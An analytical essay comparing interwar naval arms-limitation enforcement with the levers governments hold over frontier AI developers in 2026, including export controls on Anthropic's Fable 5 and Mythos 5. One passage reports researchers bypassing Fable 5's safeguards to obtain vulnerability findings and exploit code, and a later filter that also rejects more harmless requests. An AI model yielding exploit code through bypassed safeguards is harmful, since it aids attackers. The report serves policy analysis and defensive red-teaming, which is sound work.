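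Restraint is still possible despite this. Anthropic has already delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported. When the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz's less generous reading of the prospectus is that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. In either case, Anthropic would decide whether to slow down, not the government.

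### Permits, power, land and protection

A government that buys little AI can still decide whether anyone may build a data center. The 3.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's early agreements is about the output of three or four large nuclear reactors, and the company lists delays in power connections, including permit delays, among its risks. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Access to the grid is clearly worth a lot to Anthropic, which, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need.

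This gives governments power over how fast the industry grows, but much less over what it does with the computers it already has. Refusing a permit doesn't switch off a working data center. It also can't target training alone, because the same building can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. The commission's orders concern who gets connected and who pays, and would apply equally to a data center that never trained a frontier model.

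Land permits raise a further difficulty, because another company may hold them. Anthropic is moving toward leasing computing capacity from partners that provide the sites and power and handle day-to-day operation. It also depends heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which provide computing power and brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A government that wanted to influence Anthropic quickly might do better to act through those three companies, but it would need legal authority over them, because they don't depend on its purchases either.

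Offering protection gives a government only limited leverage over AI developers. Developers want to keep foreign governments and competitors from stealing their models, and a government could offer to help in return for restraint, but a company can decline. Threatening to withhold that help would be self-defeating, because a government has even less control over a model that a foreign rival has stolen.

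In June 2026 the Commerce Department, acting as a regulator, imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply.

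## When the legislature does nothing: the US Navy below its quotas before 1934

At the end of 1933 the naval treaties allowed the United States 1,186,000 tons of warships. It owned almost 90 percent of that, but 288 of its 372 ships had passed the age at which the treaties let a navy replace them (generally 20 years for large surface ships, 16 for small ones and 13 for submarines). According to a 1966 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for American naval officers, the other 84 ships totaled 708,550 tons, or about 60 percent of the allowance. The navy had fallen this far behind because Congress had not paid for replacements, not because any treaty required it.

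### Two votes for every ship

Congress normally had to vote twice before the navy could build a ship. An authorization permitted the ship and often capped its cost, and an appropriation supplied the money. Until 1934 Congress treated warships much like public works, passing new bills of both kinds each year.

A ship could therefore be blocked or delayed at several points. The president could leave it out of his budget, and Congress could reject it in either vote or provide so little money that the work dragged on for years. The navy would have had to get past all of these obstacles to exceed a treaty quota.

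Congress can authorize warships without funding them, and the two steps are easy to confuse. In May 1924 a press report from Washington, *The Appropriation Bill*, announced that the House had passed a naval appropriation for eight scout cruisers and six river gunboats. The Senate passed the bill in December, and Taranaki Daily News' *America's Navy* (1924) described it as providing for $111 million of spending on the cruisers and on refitting six battleships. But the resulting law, Congress' *War-ships. H. R. 8687, act to authorize alterations to certain naval vessels* (1924), only authorized the work, and the navy still had to ask for the money.

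Congress authorized the next big program five years later. *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929) allowed the president to start fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier by July 1931, at a total cost of up to $274 million. President Coolidge signed it on 13 February 1929, after meeting congressional leaders to discuss how to pay for the ships. According to *U.S. Cruiser Bill Approved*, the leaders seemed willing to limit other spending.

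The navy placed some orders quickly. Later in 1929 it hired New York Shipbuilding, the company that had launched the doomed battleship Washington, to build the cruiser Indianapolis. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Contract for the Construction of Indianapolis Light Cruiser No 35* (1929) begins by citing the new act as the navy's authority to buy the ship. But in March 1934, more than two and a half years after the deadline, six of the fifteen cruisers were still unbuilt.

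The London Treaty of 1930 accounts for part of that delay. The acts of 1924 and 1929 authorized 23 cruisers, which would have totaled about 230,000 tons at close to 10,000 tons each. The treaty allowed the United States only 180,000 tons of cruisers with large guns. The United States could not legally have finished the program as planned, although it could have built the remaining ships with smaller guns under a separate quota.

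Most of the other delays came from the budget. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, writes that President Hoover requested no new ships during his term. In 1931 Congress cut construction money partway through the financial year at Hoover's request, and it provided none in 1932 or 1933. By Hoffman's count, Congress authorized only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines between 1923 and 1932. His figure for surface ships looks slightly low, since the two cruiser acts alone authorized more, but the total was well below what the treaties allowed.

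### How far behind the navy fell

The table combines Hoffman's figures for 1927 and 1936 with the U.S. Naval Institute's for 1933. The British cruiser comparison dates from about 1928.

| Date and class | US tonnage | US quota | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927, modern cruisers built or under construction | 155,000 | None until 1930 | Japan had 214,000. Britain had about three times the American tonnage of cruisers still under replacement age |
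| End of 1933, all limited classes, ships under replacement age | 708,550 | 1,186,000 | Quotas for the same classes came to 1,201,700 for Britain and 763,050 for Japan |
| 1936, aircraft carriers | Under 85,000 | 135,000 | Japan had 79,000, against a quota of 81,000 |

By 1933 the modern part of the American fleet was smaller than the whole fleet the treaties allowed Japan. The gap was widest in destroyers and submarines, almost all of which were over age. In 1934 Congress authorized 99,200 tons of replacement destroyers and 35,530 tons of replacement submarines, about two-thirds of the quota in each class, in addition to the ships the government had ordered in 1933.

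These figures leave out the old ships. With those ships included, the navy was only about 12 percent below its total allowance. Congressman Carl Vinson, the main sponsor of the 1934 law, told the House that the navy kept them because they were "better than nothing at all", but he also called them floating coffins. The treaties themselves counted ships under replacement age, so the larger shortfall is the better measure of what the United States had given up.

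### The money of 1933 and the act of 1934

President Roosevelt started building without waiting for the usual naval funding. He issued an executive order for new warships on 16 June 1933, paid for with economic recovery funds. Navy Secretary Claude Swanson awarded contracts for 21 ships to seven private yards on 3 August, eight days after opening the bids. The contracts totaled $129.8 million, according to Marine Review's *Naval Shipbuilding Program Contracts Awarded* (1933). Swanson assigned another 16 ships to eight navy yards.

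Hoffman calls this use of recovery money a subterfuge. That seems harsh, since the trade press reported the contracts and Congress referred to the executive order in its next naval law without objecting. Still, the episode shows that Congress can hold a navy back by doing nothing only while the president has no other money to spend on it.

The Vinson-Trammell Act, which Roosevelt signed on 27 March 1934, made it harder for the fleet to shrink by neglect. Its text, *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934), set the size of the navy at the treaty limits, which made the quotas a target in domestic law as well. The president could now replace an old ship whenever the treaties permitted, without a new authorization. Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, a history of the navy yard in Brooklyn, puts the program at 65 destroyers, 30 submarines, a carrier and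 1,184 aircraft. Hoffman says the act also included seven battleships. The act's text names none, so he may be counting ships that it would let the president replace later.

Congress still had to vote the money separately. Public works funds paid for the first twenty destroyers and submarines, but under the act the sums needed for the rest were only "authorized to be appropriated". Unused authority to build could accumulate indefinitely, and by January 1965 the navy had enough for more than 3.3 million tons of warships under this act and its successors.

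The act also divided the work between public and private builders. Navy yards had to build the first ship of each type and every second one after that, along with their engines, armor and guns. The carrier was exempt, and the president could choose another yard if he thought the rule was against the public interest. Government factories had to build at least a tenth of the aircraft, though the president could relax that requirement too.

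Congressman Frederick Dallinger, who had a navy yard and an arsenal in or near his Massachusetts district, had won a similar rule in a cruiser bill in 1928. He complained that the navy was giving most new ships to private companies even though Congress had told it in 1924 to use its own yards where it could. Vinson thought private yards built ships "a great deal cheaper" but wanted to keep the navy yards as a check on their prices. The navy's own cost comparison in 1928 reached no firm conclusion, and much depended on whether the cost of a new ship should include facilities that the navy maintained for emergencies anyway. Congress removed the rule in 1992, according to the U.S. Code (2010).

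Private builders also faced a limit on profits, which Congressman Charles Tobey added to the bill when people still remembered profiteering in the First World War. A contractor had to pay the Treasury any profit above 10 percent of the contract price. The limit applied to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $10,000, and officials could inspect the company's factories and books. In 1936 Congress changed the calculation to cover all of a company's contracts completed in the same tax year, so a loss on one ship could offset a high profit on another.

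None of these rules let a yard, whether navy or private, start work without an appropriation. But dividing the work between the two probably made Congress more willing to provide one, because it promised jobs in districts with either kind of yard.

Congress's acts of 1929 and 1934 both let the president suspend the construction they authorized if the United States signed a new agreement to limit navies. Many members resented the scrapping of unfinished battleships after 1922, so the 1934 act protected ships already under construction when it passed, but not ships started later.

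### Was it the treaty or the budget?

A treaty limit restrains a country only if the country would otherwise exceed it. Congress repeatedly refused money for carriers that the treaty allowed, so the treaty was not the reason the navy lacked them. The same is true of destroyers and submarines, which had no quotas before 1930. Cruisers are a mixed case, because the London Treaty ruled out part of a program that Congress was already slow to fund.

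The treaties mattered most for battleships, which the navy valued above everything else. Its senior board put modernizing them first in its budget requests and carriers last. But the navy's wishes did not determine the fleet's size, and Hoffman thinks the American and British fleets would have been no larger without any treaty. Congress had rejected President Wilson's plan for a larger building program in 1919 and slowed the one it had already approved. Naval spending then fell to a sixth of its 1918 level. Comparing it with a war year exaggerates the cut, but the 1919 votes are good evidence that Congress wanted a smaller navy before anyone had negotiated a quota.

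By contrast, the U.S. Naval Institute's article describes the period as unilateral disarmament and calls the experiment dangerous and unsuccessful, because Britain and Japan put the money they saved on battleships into other warships. Congressman Fred Britten made a similar complaint in the Otago Daily Times' *The American Navy* (1929), saying that every country except the United States had violated the principles agreed at Washington. Other countries' cruiser building did not break the Washington Treaty, but it left the United States behind.

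Underbuilding may also have weakened the American position at the Geneva conference of 1927, which failed to extend the limits to smaller warships. Hughes had unfinished battleships to trade away at Washington, but the United States had no comparable cruiser program in 1927. Congress authorized fifteen cruisers in February 1929, and fourteen months later Britain and Japan accepted cruiser quotas.

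That sequence fits the critics' argument but doesn't prove it. Britten himself blamed the failure at Geneva on the American delegates' refusal to accept the kind of cruisers that suited Britain. A larger American program would not have removed that disagreement. By 1930 the Depression had also begun, and the Japanese government wanted to save money.

There is less evidence that American restraint encouraged Japan to build. Japan's new construction programs fell to their lowest level since the war in 1930–31, when Hoover was asking for no new ships. Hoffman attributes this to the new treaty and to a government in Tokyo that wanted to comply with it and cut spending. He blames the earlier cruiser race on the absence of any limit. But two years is a short test, and by the end of 1934 Japan had given notice that it would leave the treaty system.

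Budget restraint probably explains most of the American shortfall, and it seems likely to have weakened the American bargaining position somewhat. It also gave other countries very little to rely on. Britain and Japan could expect the United States to stay within its quotas, because exceeding them would have required votes that Congress was unlikely to give. But they had no promise that it would stay 40 percent below, and Roosevelt began to close the gap within four months of taking office. The quotas between states expired at the end of 1936, but they lasted longer in American law. Congress (1938) did not raise the authorized tonnage of capital ships and carriers above them until May 1938.

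### Why inaction has the opposite effect on AI

If Congress had refused to vote on naval matters at all, the navy would have started no new ships and stayed under its quotas. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so they keep training models even if Congress refuses to vote on AI. If the United States promised another country that no company on its territory would train a model above a certain size, Congress could break that promise by failing to pass a law.

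This changes who benefits from delay. In the 1920s, opponents of a larger navy had to win at only one stage of a long process. Today opponents of a limit on AI have that advantage, because they can stop a bill in committee, on the floor of either chamber or at the president's desk.

They have not yet had to use most of those chances. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting the training of frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee in July but none had reached the House floor. The bills mostly concerned research and technology programs. The safety rules for the most powerful systems were in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, but a promise to another country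 would need rules that applied nationwide.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development of a frontier model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's survey of pending proposals, also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public. That bill comes closer to a general ceiling on training. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that one of the FRONTIER Act's two main authors was still rewriting it and might go ahead without the other.

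Members will have to reintroduce any of these bills that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and many of their incoming members want stricter rules, but President Trump can still veto a bill.

Congress has meanwhile acted on other parts of AI policy. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that its defense act for 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the White House expects the law to allow more data centers to be built, though their owners must plan to pay for the extra electricity they need. If the White House is right, the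 law will give developers more computing power for training.

On the same day, three bills to restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment won the last approval they needed to go into the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills still had to pass. Their main purpose is to keep advanced chips away from China, and an American developer could go on training in the United States as before.

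A president who promised today to limit training would therefore have to rely on older laws or on the companies' cooperation. Even the FRONTIER Act might not be enough, because a model could exceed a treaty limit without posing an imminent catastrophe. The naval acts of 1929 and 1934 suggest a more direct approach, in which Congress could authorize the president in advance to suspend training runs if the United States signed an agreement limiting them. But the law would have to go further than the naval clauses did and cover work that the government had not ordered.

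## Warships built for foreign navies

The Washington Treaty covered some ships that none of its parties had ordered, because private yards also built for foreign navies. During the First World War, the Admiralty wanted a battlecruiser that a British yard was building for Chile. A minister told the Commons that Chile had agreed to give the ship up but complained that losing it would upset its naval plans (Hansard, 1918). Shea (1916), in *The Ambassador in Chile (Shea) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Britain had also offered Chile five submarines to make up for delays to its other ships.

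A treaty that limited only a government's own orders would not have covered warships built for foreign navies. A navy could have stayed within its quota while private yards nearby held half-finished battleships that it could take over in a war.

### Articles XV to XVIII

Three articles of the 1922 treaty contained the jurisdiction clause. They limited the size of capital ships, aircraft carriers and smaller warships built on a party's territory. Articles XV to XVIII dealt with foreign navies.

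Article XV applied the treaty's limits to ships built for countries outside it. This mattered mostly for guns, which the other articles limited only on the parties' own ships. Article XV also barred the parties' yards from building aircraft carriers above 27,000 tons for outsiders, though each party could build two of up to 33,000 tons for itself.

The article set no limit on how many ships a yard could export, and foreign orders did not count toward the building country's quota. A British yard could therefore have built several 35,000-ton battleships for Spain while Britain had promised to build none for itself.

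Article XVI required a government to tell the other parties when a yard on its territory signed a contract to build a warship for a country outside the treaty, and when the yard laid the keel. The government also had to report the ship's displacement and main dimensions, but not its guns, even though Article XV limited them (UK Treaty Series).

Article XVII prohibited a party at war from using a warship that its yards were building for another country or had not yet delivered. It made no exception for cases where the buyer agreed, as Chile had.

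Article XVIII stopped governments from giving or selling their own warships to foreign navies. In 1936 Brazil asked to buy ten American cruisers over ten years, as newer ships replaced them. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Argentina (Weddell)*, Acting Secretary Phillips liked the idea of American republics using similar ships, but said the sale seemed impossible because the navy could not spare the cruisers for some years and the new London treaty was about to repeat the ban on transfers. The treaty probably made little difference, since the navy wanted to keep the ships anyway.

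In a report kept in the Papers Past archive, New Zealand's delegate at Washington listed the size limits on foreign orders and the ban on wartime use among the treaty's "supplementary restrictions".

### What the later treaties added

The two London treaties extended the jurisdiction clause to more kinds of ship. The table shows the largest ship that a yard in a party's territory was allowed to build for a state outside the treaty.

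| Type of ship | 1922 treaty | 1930 treaty | 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | No change | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if Japan or Italy rejected the lower figure) |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 6.1-inch guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | No change | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
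| Submarines | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

The 1930 changes had very little effect on exports. In the text on NavWeaps, the new limits applied at once to ships built by or for the parties, but to foreign orders only after all five countries had ratified. The negotiators presumably didn't want British or Japanese yards to lose orders to French and Italian ones. If France and Italy ratified in November 1936, as the British treaty record states, the export limits were in force for about eight weeks.

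The second article of the 1936 treaty applied the jurisdiction clause to every class of ship that the treaty limited. Governments now had to report the guns, engines and speed of ships that their yards built for outsiders, according to the text on NavWeaps. But the four-month wait before laying a keel applied only to a party's own ships. The treaty kept the ban on transfers and dropped the ban on using undelivered foreign ships in wartime.

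All three treaties left several kinds of work unrestricted. Destroyers were so far below the limits that a yard could build almost any design for anyone. The treaties also did not cover guns, armor and shells sold without a ship. In 1922 Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy tried to add naval equipment to the British bill, but the chairman ruled the amendment out of order because the treaty did not cover such equipment (Hansard).

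Builders in countries that had not signed were free to ignore the limits. Captain Elliot, the MP who worried about German engineers in Spain, also suggested that Soviet Russia might profit by building oversized ships for other countries. After 1936 the limits no longer bound Japan or Italy either, which left more builders free to ignore them.

### Small orders from Siam and Chile

In July 1923, five weeks before the Washington Treaty's limits took effect, British yards were building only one warship for a foreign government, a coastal motor boat for Siam (Hansard (1923)). The treaty can't have caused the lack of foreign orders, since it allowed far larger ships.

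Chile later bought six destroyers from Thornycroft, a private British builder, which launched them in 1928. Naval Encyclopedia's *Armada de Chile 1947-1990* calls them the Serrano class. The treaty required Britain to report the contract but did not affect the design.

Chile's naval journal, *Revista de Marina*, describes an argument in the 1930s over whether to order cruisers with 8-inch or 6-inch guns. The Royal Navy itself had turned to 6-inch designs after 1930. A post in *Cruisers for South America*, a discussion on a ship design web forum, claims that John Brown, a private yard in Scotland, offered Chile a cruiser with six 8-inch guns, then learned that the 1936 treaty prohibited the ship even for a foreign buyer.

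*Cruisers for South America* cites no document for this story, so it is weak evidence. The story does fit the treaty, which ruled out new cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches until 1943. If it is true, the treaty stopped a private company from selling a ship that it wanted to build and Chile wanted to buy. But the sale might have failed anyway, because Chile hoped to pay in nitrates, which put off some builders. When war began in September 1939, Chile still had no new cruisers.

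### The Soviet battleship

In 1936 the Soviet government commissioned Sam Carp, who claimed to be Premier Molotov's brother-in-law, to buy $100 million worth of battleships and other equipment in the United States, according to Papers Past's *Soviet Warships*. The first ship he sought would have been within the treaty limits. In August 1937 Evening Star's *Battleship Construction* reported that a Soviet commission wanted a 35,000-ton battleship with nine 16-inch guns, and then three more like it.

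The plans soon grew, and by the end of 1937 the New York naval architects Gibbs & Cox apparently had a Soviet request for a 62,000-ton ship with 18-inch guns, according to *gigantic russian battleships according* (2011), on the naval history blog warshipsresearch. Only months earlier, the Soviet Union had agreed with Britain to follow the 1936 limits unless Japan exceeded them (Naval Gazing (2019)). Those limits included a maximum of 35,000 tons, which the American government had also promised to enforce on its territory.

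In the first half of 1938, Admiral Leahy, the head of the US Navy, saw plans for a ship of about 60,000 tons. According to Green's *Memoranda by the Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control*, Leahy had no objection to an American yard building it, but left the decision to the State Department because governments were renegotiating the maximum size. Leahy also thought the navy might want to take over the ship in an emergency. Article XVII would have prohibited such a takeover in wartime, but it had expired in 1936.

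The 1936 treaty let its parties exceed the size limits if a country outside it built larger ships. In the talks over a new limit, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom* gave 45,000 tons as the lowest Washington would accept. The State Department sent its decision on the Soviet project to Gibbs & Cox and the Soviet ambassador on 17 June. According to warshipsresearch, the government did not object to a 45,000-ton battleship with 16-inch guns.

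The treaty may partly explain why the ship's design shrank by 17,000 tons, since the June letters dealt with treaty limits. But the same blog says Gibbs & Cox itself considered the larger design unrealistic, and the new limit was the size the US Navy wanted for its own battleships. In August 1939 Britain changed its agreement with the Soviet Union in the same way, raising the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons (Wairarapa Times-Age's *Russian Navy* (1939)).

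No American yard built the battleship at either size. Gibbs & Cox turned the order down in November 1939, after the government had said repeatedly for two years that it did not object. The reasons have more to do with how the United States controlled arms exports than with the treaty.

### Licences in Britain and the United States

Britain relied on the Admiralty licences that the Treaties of Washington Act had introduced. If a company denied that its ship was a warship, the Admiralty's decision was final. But its powers under the act went no further than the treaty, so disliking Chile's foreign policy would not have been grounds for stopping Thornycroft's destroyers.

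The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870 already made it illegal to build or equip a ship for either side in a war between two foreign countries. The minister in charge of the 1922 bill told the Commons that an Admiralty licence would not protect a company against that law (Hansard).

The American system gave officials more discretion. They applied the Neutrality Acts of 1935 and 1937, the rules on the arms trade and the Espionage Act of 1917 to the warship orders, according to the US State Department's *Index* to its papers on the Soviet Union. A company that wanted to sell a design abroad sent its plans to the State Department, which passed them to the navy. Naval experts checked the plans for military secrets, and the State Department based its answer on their findings.

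The navy could therefore block a ship that the treaty allowed. In May 1939 it objected on grounds of secrecy to releasing Gibbs & Cox's destroyer plans to the Soviet Union, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to Gibbs and Cox, Inc*. That September the navy told the State Department that secrecy had been its only reason so far for objecting to any part of the Soviet project.

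Companies also worried about what officials hadn't put in writing. William Gibbs, who ran Gibbs & Cox, had told the Soviet buyers that he would not draw a battleship for a foreign government unless Washington wanted him to. According to the US State Department, he started work only after receiving a hint that Washington would favor the plans. He had heard that some naval officers opposed the sale, and he feared they would make trouble for him and the shipbuilders, so he then tried to get Leahy and Green to say that the ship would benefit the United States. Both men would say only that the government had no objection.

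President Roosevelt favored the sale, but the private companies seem to have been unwilling to risk offending the navy, their main customer, without a clear instruction. The navy therefore had influence over exports that no treaty or statute had given it.

### Control without ownership

The British law shows that a government can control what private yards build for foreigners without owning the yards or restricting their other work. The John Brown story, if true, suggests that the limit held even when yards badly needed orders.

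The building of warships for foreign navies was probably unusually easy to control, because inspectors had years to notice that a battleship was too large, and a company that evaded them would still have had to get the ship out of the harbor and find a government to buy it.

The timing also helped. Colonel Wedgwood, an MP and warship designer, told the Commons in 1922 that the big armament firms would have stopped the bill ten or fifteen years earlier, and would have accused the Admiralty of using inspections to pass one company's secrets to another. Wedgwood put their acceptance of the bill in 1922 down to a change of spirit, but the shortage of foreign orders must have made it easier, since a company with no foreign orders loses little by accepting limits on them.

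The American case also depended partly on state ownership. In 1937 Leahy said that Bethlehem, the private shipbuilder the Soviet buyers approached first, could not supply suitable armor without the navy's help. According to the US State Department, he also thought only the navy's own arsenals could make 16-inch guns in the United States.

Components and designs would have been harder to control. By early 1938 Carp's company was seeking two contracts, one for a battleship built in the United States and another for plans, armament and materials that the Soviet Union would use for construction at home (US State Department). The jurisdiction clause would probably not have covered the second contract, because the construction would have taken place outside every party's territory. The American government would have had to rely on export licences and secrecy rules. Export controls on AI models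 face a similar difficulty, since a company can send a model abroad as a file or let foreign customers use it remotely.

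## What governments can order AI developers to do

In the 1930s the US government used its arms export rules to decide which warship designs could go abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same kind of power to AI when Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night.

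The order is the clearest test so far of what a government can make a frontier AI developer do. It affected the use of models Anthropic had already trained.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was given only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

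Lutnick's letter put the models under export controls everywhere outside the United States and for foreign nationals inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. This follows the established "deemed export" rule, under which export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it abroad.

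CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But the letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans too. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship in advance could probably have kept serving Americans, so the next order of this kind might cut off far fewer users.

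Customers who had built Fable 5 into their own software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, still worked. The National Law Review advised companies to look for internal tools that might send requests to the restricted models, since a foreign employee's use of such a tool could count as an export.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter did not specify the security concern. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

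Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little from foreign hackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product, but it also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing center found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Mowshowitz thought the government's justification looked flimsy in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*.

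The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and it promised officials earlier access to future models for testing.

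Very little of this concerned nationality. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5, with a stricter filter that also rejected more harmless requests. The Commerce Department seems to have used a rule about who may receive a technology to get its safeguards changed.

The government could presumably switch off Anthropic's models again. Fortune (2026) described the possibility that it might do so whenever it saw fit as a risk to the company's stock market listing. Fortune also said that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts, but these bring in very little of its revenue. The government's power to cut off everyone else's access better explains why Anthropic cooperated.

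Anthropic negotiated its way out of the order, so no court ruled on whether it was lawful. A legal challenge would have been difficult. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities. Commerce's main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but its case would be narrower than Anthropic's was against the Pentagon.

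### What the order left alone

According to Anthropic, the order did not require the company to stop training models or delete stored ones. American employees could lawfully keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept both models intact, improved the safeguards while the order was in force, and brought Fable 5 back online within a day of the order's end.

The order might have slowed some research, because foreign employees lost access as well. If the Commerce Department applied a similar ban to a model still in training, a developer might have to take its foreign researchers off the project. That could seriously set back a company that recruits worldwide. But a team of Americans could continue the work on the same computers, and officials could not use the rule to stop them.

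An export control takes effect only at delivery, even if "delivery" now includes letting a foreign colleague type a question into an AI model. Britain's 1922 law went further by requiring a shipyard to have a licence to build a warship as well as to deliver one.

Export controls are a poor way to keep a promise of restraint to a rival. Suppose the United States promised China that it would hold back a dangerous model, then barred only foreigners from using it. American companies and agencies would still have the model, and China would be worse off than if both countries could buy access. Britain would have done something similar in 1922 if it had stopped selling battleships abroad but kept building them for the Royal Navy.

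### Requests, accords and emergency powers

The US government, the EU and China each have several other ways to influence developers. These differ in which stage of a model's life cycle they affect and whether a company may refuse.

| Measure | What it reaches | Does it bind? | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Sale to foreigners and their use of a model | Yes | The company, on narrow grounds |
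| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Testing before public release | No | A company can simply decline |
| US request about GPT-5.6 | Release, by limiting the first customers | Apparently not | There may be no formal decision to challenge |
| US Defense Production Act | Government orders, supplies and information | Yes | The company, in court |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Companies' internal controls and audits | No | A company can withdraw |
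| EU AI Act | Release and sale in Europe, with some duties that start earlier | Yes | The company, in the EU courts |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Release to the public in mainland China | Yes | The company in principle, with poor prospects |

President Trump signed the executive order ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order set up a system for the government to spend up to a month vetting the most advanced models for national security risks before their public release. Participation is voluntary, according to Gulf News.

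Anthropic had worked with officials while they developed the order, and the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after its release. Under voluntary vetting, the company could therefore launch when it chose, but it had no assurance that the government wouldn't restrict the model afterwards.

In late June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers, after the US government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the resulting system as ad hoc. OpenAI may have agreed with the request, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models and might not have felt free to refuse. The naval architect William Gibbs had a similar worry in the 1930s about what naval officers might do to him later. An informal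 request can delay a release, but it is a weak basis for a treaty because the company has no obligation to keep complying.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks more powerful. Under it, the president can require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' and can, within limits, allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act's information-gathering power to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

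A president might try to stop a training run by using the Defense Production Act to allocate the necessary computers to defense work. That would be a strained use of a law intended to increase production, and the developer would probably ask a court to block it. Even if the president won, the developer could look for other computers. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a promise of restraint that relied on them would eventually need a vote.

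The White House accord has wider coverage but less force. Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. If there were a limit on training, this supervision might detect a company that broke it. But the accord is voluntary, and the government has no legal power to make a company comply.

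### Europe's power over its market

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common way to estimate a model's total is to multiply the number of parameters (its internal settings) by the number of pieces of text in its training data, and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold if it were trained on more than about 17 trillion pieces of text.

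A developer can make that calculation before training starts. The act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a large training run before the run ends. That makes this rule more useful for monitoring a training limit than anything in the Fable order.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer and run its own tests on a model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

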